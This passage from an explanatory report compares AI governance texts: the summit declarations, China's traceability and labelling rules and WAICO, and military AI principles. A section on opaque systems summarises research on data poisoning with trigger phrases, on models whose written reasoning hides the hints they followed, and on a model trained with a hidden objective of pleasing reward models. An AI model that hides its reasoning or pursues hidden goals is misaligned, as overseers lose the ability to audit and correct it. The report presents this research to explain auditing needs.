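The endorsers only "take note" of most of the initiatives, which in diplomatic texts means acknowledging that they exist without approving them or promising to join. They "recognize" the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and best practices that anyone can adapt. This part of the declaration has the most practical value for testing, because a government with few specialists could use the collection to check a chatbot before putting it into a public service. However, benchmarks don't give evaluators access to models that companies have not yet released.

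In the New Delhi Declaration's two paragraphs on secure and trusted AI, the endorsers recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest". The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "transparency". Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, lists ethical safeguards and transparency among the declaration's ambitions, but the text that governments endorsed contains neither.

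Negotiators had settled this passage before the summit began. The same wording appears in a revised draft dated 10 February, which EU governments received as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Last-minute bargaining in New Delhi therefore can't explain why the passage is so thin, although governments may have pressed for changes to earlier drafts.

The United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom all endorsed the New Delhi declaration. China had also signed at Bletchley and Paris. The American signature was more of a change, but the declaration included no commitments that the Trump administration opposed. MeriTalk, which covers US government technology, interpreted the signature as part of a shift toward voluntary safety measures. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his speech at the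 summit. Nolan reported that he wanted countries to build their own AI capabilities on top of American technology. Britain's signature is harder to explain, because Britain had refused to sign the Paris Statement for lacking substance on governance and national security, and the New Delhi text has no more on either.

According to Nolan, companies in New Delhi promised to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems, and to improve their testing in languages and cultures that existing tests neglect. Governments can use the usage statistics to learn about AI's effects on jobs and skills, and better tests in Hindi or Swahili show how well a model works for people who speak those languages. But neither promise obliges a company to disclose whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

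### Did the summits dilute safety?

At Bletchley, governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks and of actions to address them is especially urgent". In New Delhi, more than two years later, they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important", without calling it urgent. In the same sentence, they recognised voluntary industry measures, technical solutions and policy frameworks.

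| Text | Severe risk | Testing | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU | "Catastrophic" harm from frontier models | Developers responsible for safety testing; governments to work on metrics and tools | Developers encouraged to be open about plans to manage dangerous capabilities |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 27 countries and the EU | Chemical and biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | Governments to promote external evaluation | Encouraged throughout a system's life |
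| Paris Statement, 61 countries and blocs | None | None | A general aim, with a promise of further work |
| New Delhi Declaration, 90 countries and two organisations | None | Benchmarks in a voluntary collection | None |

Critics made much the same complaint after the Paris and New Delhi summits. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called Paris a "missed opportunity" and wanted the next summit to prepare for AI's security threats and economic disruption, according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*. After New Delhi, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever". None of it reached the official outcome. Dawn reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public.

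Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, regretted the lack of progress on common rules but welcomed the move away from the earlier focus on AI safety. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, told Nolan it was a good sign that companies had made any commitments in New Delhi. He hoped they would lead to binding agreements between governments.

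The Indian hosts argued that wide participation is valuable in itself. India's government magazine, New India Samachar, presented the declaration as an advance for "AI for All", based on equity, access and cooperation (*The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration*, 2026). The hosts did not accept that they had neglected safety, and spoke of putting "human safety and dignity at the heart of AI" (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed*). A year earlier, as co-host in Paris, Prime Minister Narendra Modi had called for governance and standards to manage the risks of AI, The Wire reported.

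The hosts have a reasonable case on access. The Seoul ministers' provision on external evaluation covers only models developed in the signatories' own countries, and most of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi text have no frontier developer. Bhutan and the Gambia would have nothing to evaluate under such a provision and would gain little from it unless someone shared the results. Affordable computing power, training and testing tools are more immediately useful to their governments.

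But the New Delhi text could have addressed severe risk as well as access. Of the 28 countries that accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, all except Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi text, so India could have asked them to repeat a sentence they had already approved. More than sixty other endorsers had not signed the Bletchley Declaration, and a similar sentence in New Delhi would have put them on record for the first time.

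The growing number of signatories only partly explains why the declarations' language changed. The United States and China both accepted strong language at Bletchley, while the Seoul Declaration, with only eleven signatories, has no language on severe risk. France and India also chose broader agendas than Britain had, and a new American administration with little interest in international oversight took office three weeks before the Paris summit. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes a shift in focus from safety in Britain and South Korea to action in Paris and then to the spread of AI in New Delhi. That shift matches the hosts' priorities at least as closely as it matches the number of signatories.

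The later texts didn't cancel the earlier ones, so a government that signed at Bletchley can still cite that declaration when it asks a company for test results. But it can't claim that the wider New Delhi group made the same request.

### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Federal Councillor Albert Rösti announced the dates in July 2026 at the UN's Global Dialogue, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Switzerland wants developing countries to take part fully in AI and wants closer links between rule-making, science and practical use. Rösti also argued that AI governance must work in practice. He warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions, threats that are closer to UNESCO's concerns than to those of Bletchley.

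The Swiss government set out the summit's main themes in August, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). The motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities are using AI for innovation, well-being and social progress, and developing and using it reliably and responsibly. Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will be responsible for carrying out these aims. The government expects the summit to cost almost six million francs and has ruled out any influence for sponsors.

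## What does China mean by AI that can be "reviewed, monitored and traced"?

China signed the declarations at Bletchley and New Delhi, and has published a series of its own. The first, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), appeared on 20 October, twelve days before the Bletchley summit. In it, the government called on organisations that develop AI to build "trustworthy AI technologies that can be reviewed, monitored, and traced". The initiative didn't say who would do the reviewing, but China's domestic rules make it fairly clear that companies keep the records and do much of the checking, and the state supervises them.

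### Four words from 2019

In Chinese, the phrase is a list of four qualities. The list appears in UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025), a set of policy texts that China submitted to a UN commission on science and technology.

| Chinese | Pronunciation | Official English | Closer meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 可审核 | kě shěnhé | can be reviewed | open to checking and approval |
| 可监督 | kě jiāndū | can be monitored | open to supervision |
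| 可追溯 | kě zhuīsù | can be traced | can be followed back to its source |
| 可信赖 | kě xìnlài | trustworthy (2023), reliable (2024) | can be relied on |

The English is a little more neutral than the Chinese. *Jiāndū*, translated as "monitored", means supervision by a regulator or a superior, whereas the English word suggests an engineer watching a dashboard. *Shěnhé*, translated as "reviewed", is the ordinary word for checking an application before approving it, and for Chinese internet platforms' checks on users' posts. Neither Chinese word implies that the reviewer is independent of the government.

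The four words are older than the Initiative. In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its principles, an expert committee on AI governance, the 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会 (2019), issued eight principles for responsible AI in China. Under the fifth, AI systems should keep improving their transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability, and should "gradually" achieve the four qualities listed in the Initiative, in the same order.

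The Initiative keeps the four words but leaves out "gradually". It also omits transparency, and asks developers to improve explainability and predictability instead. Leaving out transparency may not have been deliberate, but it matters because a government can review and trace a system without telling the public anything.

A second translation problem is that *ānquán* (安全) means both safety and security. Stanford DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of the committee's principles uses "safe/secure" to keep both meanings, but official translators have chosen one or the other. The Initiative calls for AI that is more "secure", and the Shanghai Declaration, nine months later, calls for "safety", though the Chinese word is the same in both. Readers who compare only the English versions could mistake this difference in translation for a change of policy.

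### From the Shanghai Declaration to AI agents

China hosts a World AI Conference in Shanghai every July, and since 2024 the conference has produced a governance text each year. The first, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), repeats the four words in a different context. Under the Initiative, developers were to build reviewable and traceable technology, while the Declaration says that "we" recognise the need "to strengthen regulation" and to develop such technology. The phrase now appears alongside regulation, which is the work of governments.

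The Initiative proposed a system for testing and assessing AI according to its level of risk, but did not say who would run it. The Shanghai Declaration encourages each country to set up such a system in light of its own conditions, together with laws and an ethics review for science and technology. It says industry should then add its own, faster-moving rules. Neither text defines any risk levels, though a system that helps to run a power station would presumably need a much heavier check than one that recommends songs. The declaration also uses a weak verb for regulation, "recognize".

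A year later, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs dropped the full phrase and developed only the part about traceability. The tenth of its thirteen points calls for efforts to "explore traceability management systems for AI services" in order to prevent misuse and abuse. This changes traceability from a property of a technology to an administrative system for services, such as a chatbot or an image generator that a company runs for the public. The stated purpose is also narrower than the OECD's, which is accountability in general.

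The same point mentions transparency again, along with interpretability. Other parts of the plan relate to review. The plan says that public bodies should regularly assess the safety of the AI they use in health care, education and transport, and that international standards bodies, including ISO and the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, should speed up work on technical standards. It also says that leading countries should help to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", so that one country could accept another's tests. These platforms could save poorer countries a lot of money if those countries have reason to trust the tests.

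The 2026 text extends tracing to data and to AI agents, which are systems that take actions over many steps with little human input. According to the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), data should be "manageable, controllable and traceable". The stated reasons are mostly economic: secure and orderly data flows, efficient use, and property rights. Tracing data this way would show who supplied a dataset and who may use it. It might also help an investigator learn why a model gave a bad answer, but the statement doesn't include that purpose.

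The statement says agents "must operate with clearly defined decision-making authority and behavioral boundaries", and with mechanisms for tracing their behaviour and warning of risks. For example, a company that uses an agent to buy supplies might allow it to compare prices and draft an order, but require an employee to approve any payment. A log would show which suppliers the agent contacted and what it ordered, and an alert would go out if it tried to pay without approval. These requirements are more specific than anything in the Bletchley or New Delhi declarations, neither of which mentions records of what an agent did. The statement does not say how long companies should keep the log or who may read it.

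The word "must" in the English version is partly the translator's choice. The Chinese version, 中国网's *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明（全文）* (2026), uses the verb *yīngdāng* (应当) for agents and also to open its advice on data, where the English has "should". Chinese legislators use *yīngdāng* to create duties, but in a conference statement it can only express a recommendation.

The same statement asks the world's leading AI companies to proceed prudently, fit large models with "necessary guardrails" and deploy frontier models safely. It names finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport as infrastructure that advanced models could threaten. These concerns are closer to Bletchley's than those in most of China's earlier texts. The statement doesn't mention outside evaluation of such models before release.

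### Who stands behind each text?

| Date | Text | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | The Chinese government |
| July 2024 | Shanghai Declaration | The Shanghai conference, with no list of signatories |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | The Shanghai conference, with no list of signatories |
| July 2025 | BRICS leaders' statement on AI governance | The leaders of the BRICS countries |
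| July 2026 | Chair's statement | China, as chair of the Shanghai conference |
| July 2026 | Agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 states at first, 38 by November |

The wording of the Shanghai texts can mislead readers about who agreed to them. The 2024 declaration repeatedly uses phrases such as "we agree" and "we resolve" but names nobody who agreed. The 2026 statement presents its positions as those of "the Conference". Representatives of more than 100 countries and international organisations attended, including the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, but attendance doesn't commit a government to the chair's statement. Tanner and colleagues report that five Chinese ministries organised the event with the Shanghai city government. The statement is therefore good evidence of Chinese policy, but not of any other government's.

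China has wider backing elsewhere, as it had at the UN for its capacity-building resolution. BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a leaders' statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025. The leaders wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, respect for each country's sovereignty and regulations, and better access to the technology for developing countries. India and Brazil also negotiated the text, so it shows which Chinese positions other large states share, and these are mainly about who should make the rules.

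### What the words require inside China

The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which is guidance without legal force, links the international phrase to domestic practice. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published it in September 2024 and said it wrote the framework to implement the Initiative. One of its measures is a traceability management system for AI services, which the Shanghai conference proposed internationally in almost the same words ten months later. Under this measure, AI systems that serve the public would carry digital certificates to identify them, and standards would govern the labelling of AI output from creation through distribution.

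The committee also proposed that developers register systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity, or in particular sectors. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added a principle on preventing loss of control. It also described risk levels in more detail, basing them on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread.

Binding rules cover part of this. In March 2025, the internet regulator and three other government bodies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September. The measures require a visible or audible label, such as a caption on a video, and a second label in the file's metadata, the hidden information stored with the file. The metadata label records that the content is synthetic, which company's service produced it and a reference number for the item.

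Suppose someone asks an app for a realistic picture of a flooded city and posts it on social media. The app adds a visible label and a hidden one. The platform must look for the hidden label and, if it finds one, tell viewers that the picture is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the user declares that the picture came from AI, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration but the platform detects other signs of AI, it marks the picture as suspected AI-generated. The platform then adds its own name and reference number to the metadata. A user may ask the app for a picture without the visible label, but the app must record who asked and keep that record for at least six months.

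This is traceability in the literal sense of *zhuīsù*, which means following a thing back to its source. An investigator can start with the picture and trace it back to the platform and the app. Older Chinese rules require services that generate synthetic media to verify their users' real identities, so the investigator may well be able to trace the picture to a named person.

The standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, deals with the model and its training data. It sets basic security requirements for generative AI services, and many of them are numerical:

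- If illegal or harmful material makes up more than 5 per cent of a data source, the developer should not collect training data from it.
- Developers should be able to show where training data came from, for example with open-source licences, contracts or records of collection.
- Testers need a bank of at least 2,000 questions. In a random sample of the model's answers, at least 90 per cent should be acceptable.
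- The model should decline at least 95 per cent of the questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those that it ought to answer.

A company could give these figures to an inspector to check. No international declaration on AI is nearly this detailed. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, so a company doesn't break the law merely by departing from it. But companies would still find it hard to ignore. Rules from 2023 require services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, and in its earlier version of the standard, TC260 told companies to submit an assessment against that version when they registered.

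The 2023 rules also settle the question the Initiative left open. Regulators may inspect a generative AI service, and its provider must give them technical help and explain the sources, size and type of its training data, how staff labelled the data, and how its algorithms work. So "can be reviewed" means, first of all, that Chinese officials can require a company to explain these things.

These rules do little for the rejected loan applicant. She could learn from a label that software wrote the bank's letter, but not why the bank refused her. A separate 2021 law on personal information protects her better. It entitles her to an explanation when an automated decision seriously affects her interests, and to refuse a decision made by a machine alone. Chinese law therefore gives individuals a right to an explanation in some cases, though the government's international texts on AI hardly mention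 it.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. President Xi Jinping took the proposal to leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum that November. On 16 July 2026, the day before the next Shanghai conference opened, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The organization will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai.

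The first signatories included China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Belarus and Serbia, and counts ten African members. *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster 央视新闻, lists eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. The total was 38 by 9 November, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report from a Foreign Ministry briefing.

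Unlike the declarations, the agreement is a treaty that states have to ratify. China became the first country to do so on 6 November, when its legislature approved the agreement in a one-sentence decision, reprinted in 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). The Foreign Ministry's spokesman still described the organisation as being in preparation. The treaty creates an institution. Official accounts of its contents mention the UN Charter, shared benefit and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", but no duty on members to test or trace anything.

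The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization's role in standards is less certain. According to Fudan University's account of his November 2025 speech, Xi hoped it would help countries cooperate on governance rules and technological standards. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body for post-Soviet states, goes further and lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open-source software. The closing paragraph of the 2026 chair's statement doesn't mention standards, and describes an organisation that helps developing countries build, use and govern AI. In November the spokesman also emphasised practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South.

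Both descriptions may turn out to be right, since a body that trains officials can also teach them which standards to use. The 2026 chair's statement separately calls for countries to recognise one another's standards. If WAICO took on that task, passing a Chinese test like the one in GB/T 45654 could give a product access to other members' markets. Nobody has published a plan for this yet.

Outside observers disagree about how much the organisation matters. Tanner and colleagues think it shows an ambition to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, Veronika Blablová argues that reading it mainly as a body for setting norms "might be the wrong starting point". She thinks it mostly brings together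 projects that China already runs with individual countries. The membership gives some support to her view. Kazakhstan signed the agreement a few weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, so at least one founding member doesn't regard joining as choosing between China and the United States.

### Who should do the reviewing?

Critics of China's approach object more to who would review AI than to the keeping of records. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, argues in the CEIAS collection that China's version of multilateralism rests on "cyber sovereignty", under which each state governs its digital space without interference from international human rights law. He writes that in practice this means deference to "state control of information". He expects WAICO to make the Chinese approach seem normal by training officials,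 setting technical standards and building networks, even if it never replaces existing bodies.

The domestic rules support this criticism. GB/T 45654 lists 31 risks that developers should keep out of training data and answers. A regulator in any country might list some of them, such as discrimination, infringement of privacy and breaches of trade secrets. But the first group is content that violates "core socialist values", beginning with incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. A model that discusses the 1989 Tiananmen protests frankly could therefore fail a safety test. Similarly, the tracing methods that identify a fraudster who faked a picture of a flood can just as easily identify someone who made a satirical cartoon of a politician.

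The danger in China's approach comes from combining labels with verified identities and a broad list of forbidden political content, in a country where courts seldom overrule the government on such matters. A hidden label that identified only the app would carry much less risk. Labelling by itself isn't a sign of authoritarian government. The EU's AI Act also requires companies to disclose certain AI-generated content, and voters everywhere have an interest in knowing whether a video is real.

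China's case begins with sovereignty. Under the Initiative, companies that supply AI to another country should respect its sovereignty and strictly obey its laws. The Chinese text adds that they should accept that country's legal jurisdiction, but the official English version omits this. The principle is attractive to a government in Laos or Togo, because its citizens use models from American and Chinese companies and it would like those companies to answer to its own regulators when something goes wrong. On paper, the principle applies to Chinese suppliers as much as to American ones.

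The second argument is about access. The Initiative asserts that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures". These phrases are obviously aimed at American restrictions on exports of advanced chips. *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) summarises Xi's speech at Shanghai in July 2026, in which he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, warned against a "new historical injustice" and promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. Blablová thinks that sudden changes in American policy on foreign access to leading models could make China look like the steadier partner. China has its own interest in making this argument, since export controls hurt its companies,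 but that doesn't make the complaint wrong for countries with no chip industry.

A third argument, which Chinese texts imply more than they state, is that governments are responsible for public safety and should therefore have the power to inspect. China's system has an advantage here over much of what the summits produced, because a Chinese regulator can keep a chatbot off the market. Cobbe and colleagues treat consequences as an essential part of accountability, and Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied could act on their findings. But China's system hasn't made the state itself more accountable. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not the assessments behind them, so outsiders can't judge whether it has reviewed a model well, or what it was looking for.

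The sovereignty principle also has a drawback, because strictly obeying local law includes obeying local censorship law. If a foreign government demands the names of people who asked a chatbot about a banned party, the Initiative gives the company no grounds for refusing, and traceable records make it easier to comply.

The Chinese approach also has a technical gap. Its rules on tracing mostly apply to services, but Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. Xinhua puts total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion. When someone runs such a model privately, no provider is there to add a hidden label, check an identity or keep a log. The Shanghai texts encourage both open source and tracing, and the Action Plan asks open-source communities to follow technical safety guidelines, but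 none of them explains how to trace a model after its developer has released it. Blablová cites research in which some leading Chinese models were easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. She suggests that WAICO could help by encouraging more rigorous safety testing. Open models would need that testing before release.

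## Why are opaque systems a security risk, and what do defence declarations require?

China's labelling rules help an investigator trace a fake picture to the app that made it. They don't help the investigator find out why a model behaved as it did, or what its developer knew about its faults before release. The first is hard to find out because of the way models learn, and the second because companies keep secrets.

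Engineers write the program that trains a model, but the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that the program adjusts. The engineers can look at every number and still not know which ones make the model misread a photograph.

Secrecy is easier to fix because a company usually knows what data it trained a model on, which tests the model failed and what incidents its customers have reported. It may withhold this information to protect trade secrets or avoid lawsuits, but it could give it to a regulator immediately.

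### How opacity becomes dangerous

Suppose an army buys software that finds military trucks in drone video. In most of the training pictures the trucks were on dirt roads, so the model learned to rely partly on dirt roads to identify them. Nobody will find that rule by reading the code, because no engineer wrote it. Test pictures from the same collection won't expose it either, because the trucks in them are also on dirt roads. The army discovers the fault when it sends the drones to a farming region and the software starts marking tractors as targets.

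An attacker can deliberately plant a flaw like this by adding misleading examples to the training data, which is called data poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 malicious documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The number hardly changed between a model with 600 million parameters and one with 13 billion, although the larger model had trained on more than 20 times as much text. Frontier models are much bigger, and gibberish is a mild form of sabotage, so the experiment doesn't prove that an attacker could sabotage a weapon this way.

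A poisoned model behaves normally until it encounters the trigger, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the poisoning. In the truck software, the trigger might be a symbol on a vehicle's roof that makes the software ignore the vehicle. The army's engineers could search the training pictures for that symbol, but only if the supplier gave them access.

Failures are also hard to predict when nobody has tampered with the system. An engineer can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear, but there is no equivalent calculation for a large learned model. The army knows how the software performed in the conditions it tested and has to guess how it will perform in others. Drones running the same version share the same weaknesses, so an enemy who finds a way to fool one can fool all of them.

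After an accident, opacity makes it hard to assign responsibility. If targeting software labels a school bus as a truck and an operator approves the strike, she may say she relied on the software. The supplier may say the army used it in conditions it wasn't built for, and the army's testers may say they never saw the training data. Without records of the tests and warnings, an investigator can't determine who was responsible, and whoever could have fixed the fault may never hear about it.

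Rival states also can't verify each other's claims. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but a drone that waits for human approval before it fires looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight. Letting foreign inspectors examine the software would give away military secrets, and they still couldn't work out everything a learned model might do. Each side therefore has a reason to assume the worst about the other.

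### How much of a model can anyone read?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the models changed their answers to match the hint, Claude's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases on average, and R1's in 39 per cent.

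In another part of the study, the researchers trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to do this more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the settings their reasoning mentioned the hint in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. An auditor learns something useful from finding a suspicious motive in a model's written reasoning, but much less from finding none.

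Interpretability tools examine a model's internal activity instead of its text. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with the hidden aim of pleasing the automated scoring systems used in its training, even where those systems had odd preferences, such as adding chocolate to recipes that didn't need any. Four teams who knew nothing about this aim then had three days to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned) and training data all succeeded, using interpretability tools, searches of the training data and cleverly chosen questions. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed.

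Four teams and one artificial model are a small sample, and developers have since replaced the models in both studies with much more capable ones. But the second study is still relevant to declarations, because only the teams with access to the model's weights and data found the problem. Governments can order companies to give auditors that access, even though they can't order them to understand their models completely.

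### What the defence texts ask for

Armed forces have obvious reasons to worry about weapons they can't understand, and several defence texts make traceability a principle in its own right.

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Under one of them, "Traceable", relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and of how the department develops and operates it, including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". This covers how engineers built the truck software, which would help to explain why it confuses tractors with trucks, but it doesn't explicitly require a log of what the software did on a given day. Making data sources auditable is also difficult when the department buys commercial models, because the supplier may not want to reveal its training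 data even to a customer.

NATO followed in October 2021 with six principles, one of which combines explainability and traceability. Members promised that their AI applications would be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with the help of "review methodologies, sources, and procedures", and that NATO or national bodies would verify and validate them. Unlike the American text, this principle does not mention documentation. Other principles require each application to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses, which would have ruled out using the truck software in farmland before testing it there. People must also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

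The alliance then set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which NATO (2022) described as a forum for members and the focal point of its efforts to put the principles into practice. NATO's revised strategy of July 2024 keeps all six principles and includes plans for alliance-wide testing and verification through a network of affiliated test centres. Three years after agreeing on the principles, members accept in the same document that NATO needs a better understanding of which laboratories, skilled testers and certification bodies are available.

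The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and revised it that November. It extends much of the Pentagon's wording to other countries. It says states should develop military AI with methods, data sources and documentation that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel", and should train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits. Under this wording, each state audits itself. In *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, Vergun reported that 47 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2023, and the total later passed 50.

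### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action, reproduced in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*. According to the Blueprint, relevant personnel should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust the outputs" of military AI. Trust is an odd item in that list, because an officer who understands that the truck software is unreliable in farmland should trust it less there.

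The third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced the most practical text of the three. Pathways to Action calls for "audit trails and documentation across the life cycle" and for incident reporting. It suggests using digital forensics and reviews after operations to work out who was responsible. It also says operators should have structured training before they use a system in the field. The text covers data poisoning, including by terrorist groups, and warns that AI's capabilities may advance faster than the methods for checking them.

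In the seventh paragraph, the endorsing states only "invite" governments, companies and others to carry out all of these provisions. A state can therefore endorse the Pathways without promising to keep audit trails. The text is still detailed enough for a defence ministry to turn it into a checklist.

| Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
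| Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 by 2024 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, February 2026 | 45 | No | No |

Support for the Pathways grew slowly. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed on the day. Three weeks later there were 40, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies. The official list in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now has 45 names, including the nuclear powers Britain, France and Pakistan.

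Delegates told Dawn that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate. They also described a prisoner's dilemma, in which all states would be safer if everyone accepted limits, but each fears being the only one to do so. That fear is more reasonable because limits are hard to verify, so a state that accepts them can't tell whether its rivals are keeping to theirs.

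Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* presents one Chinese commentator's opinion on why the two countries declined. He thinks the United States wanted to avoid constraints on transparency and keep room for "gray-zone" operations, while China found terms such as "responsible use" too vague and feared that the framework would lock in the West's technological lead. His account doesn't explain why both governments accepted the equally vague Call to Action in 2023.

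RSIS also points out that the Pathways omit two things an expert commission had recommended: a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and a permanent forum for dialogue. RSIS doubts whether there will be a fourth summit and argues that any future meeting should concentrate on putting the existing texts into practice.

### What changed in Washington?

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, changed direction in January 2026. In a strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026) told staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't behave entirely as intended. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the department to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He told staff to remove obstacles in areas including testing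 and certification, and created a board that would meet monthly and could "waive non-statutory requirements". Within 180 days, contracts for AI services were to allow "any lawful use".

In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth also redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws governing" the department's activities. That definition does not include traceability. Defense One (2026) listed responsible AI among the "blockers" that the strategy sets out to remove, but in the memorandum Hegseth redefines the term rather than abolishing it.

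In June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which pays more attention to reliability. Assurance is one of its four pillars, and the memorandum requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability includes being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it. Agencies must also make sure that no company can materially change or disable a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This gives them a strong reason to track which version of a model they are running. The memorandum gives officials 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verification.

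War on the Rocks, a defence policy magazine, doubted that this would be enough, because the memorandum named no office to take charge of assurance and directed no money to it. The first objection is slightly harsh, since the memorandum does assign named officials to draft test methods, but the objection about money is correct. The 30-day target makes assurance harder still, because it gives testers at most a month to examine a new model before it reaches the troops.

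Neither the January strategy nor the June memorandum contains the words "traceable" or "auditable". They don't mention the 2020 principles or the Political Declaration either, so they don't explicitly repeal them. But Hegseth ordered the department's existing AI guidance to be brought into line with his strategy, and the new board can change principles that exist only as policy, though not acts of Congress. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. Because that duty is set by law, it is now more secure than the 2020 principle on traceability.

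### Can an army audit itself?

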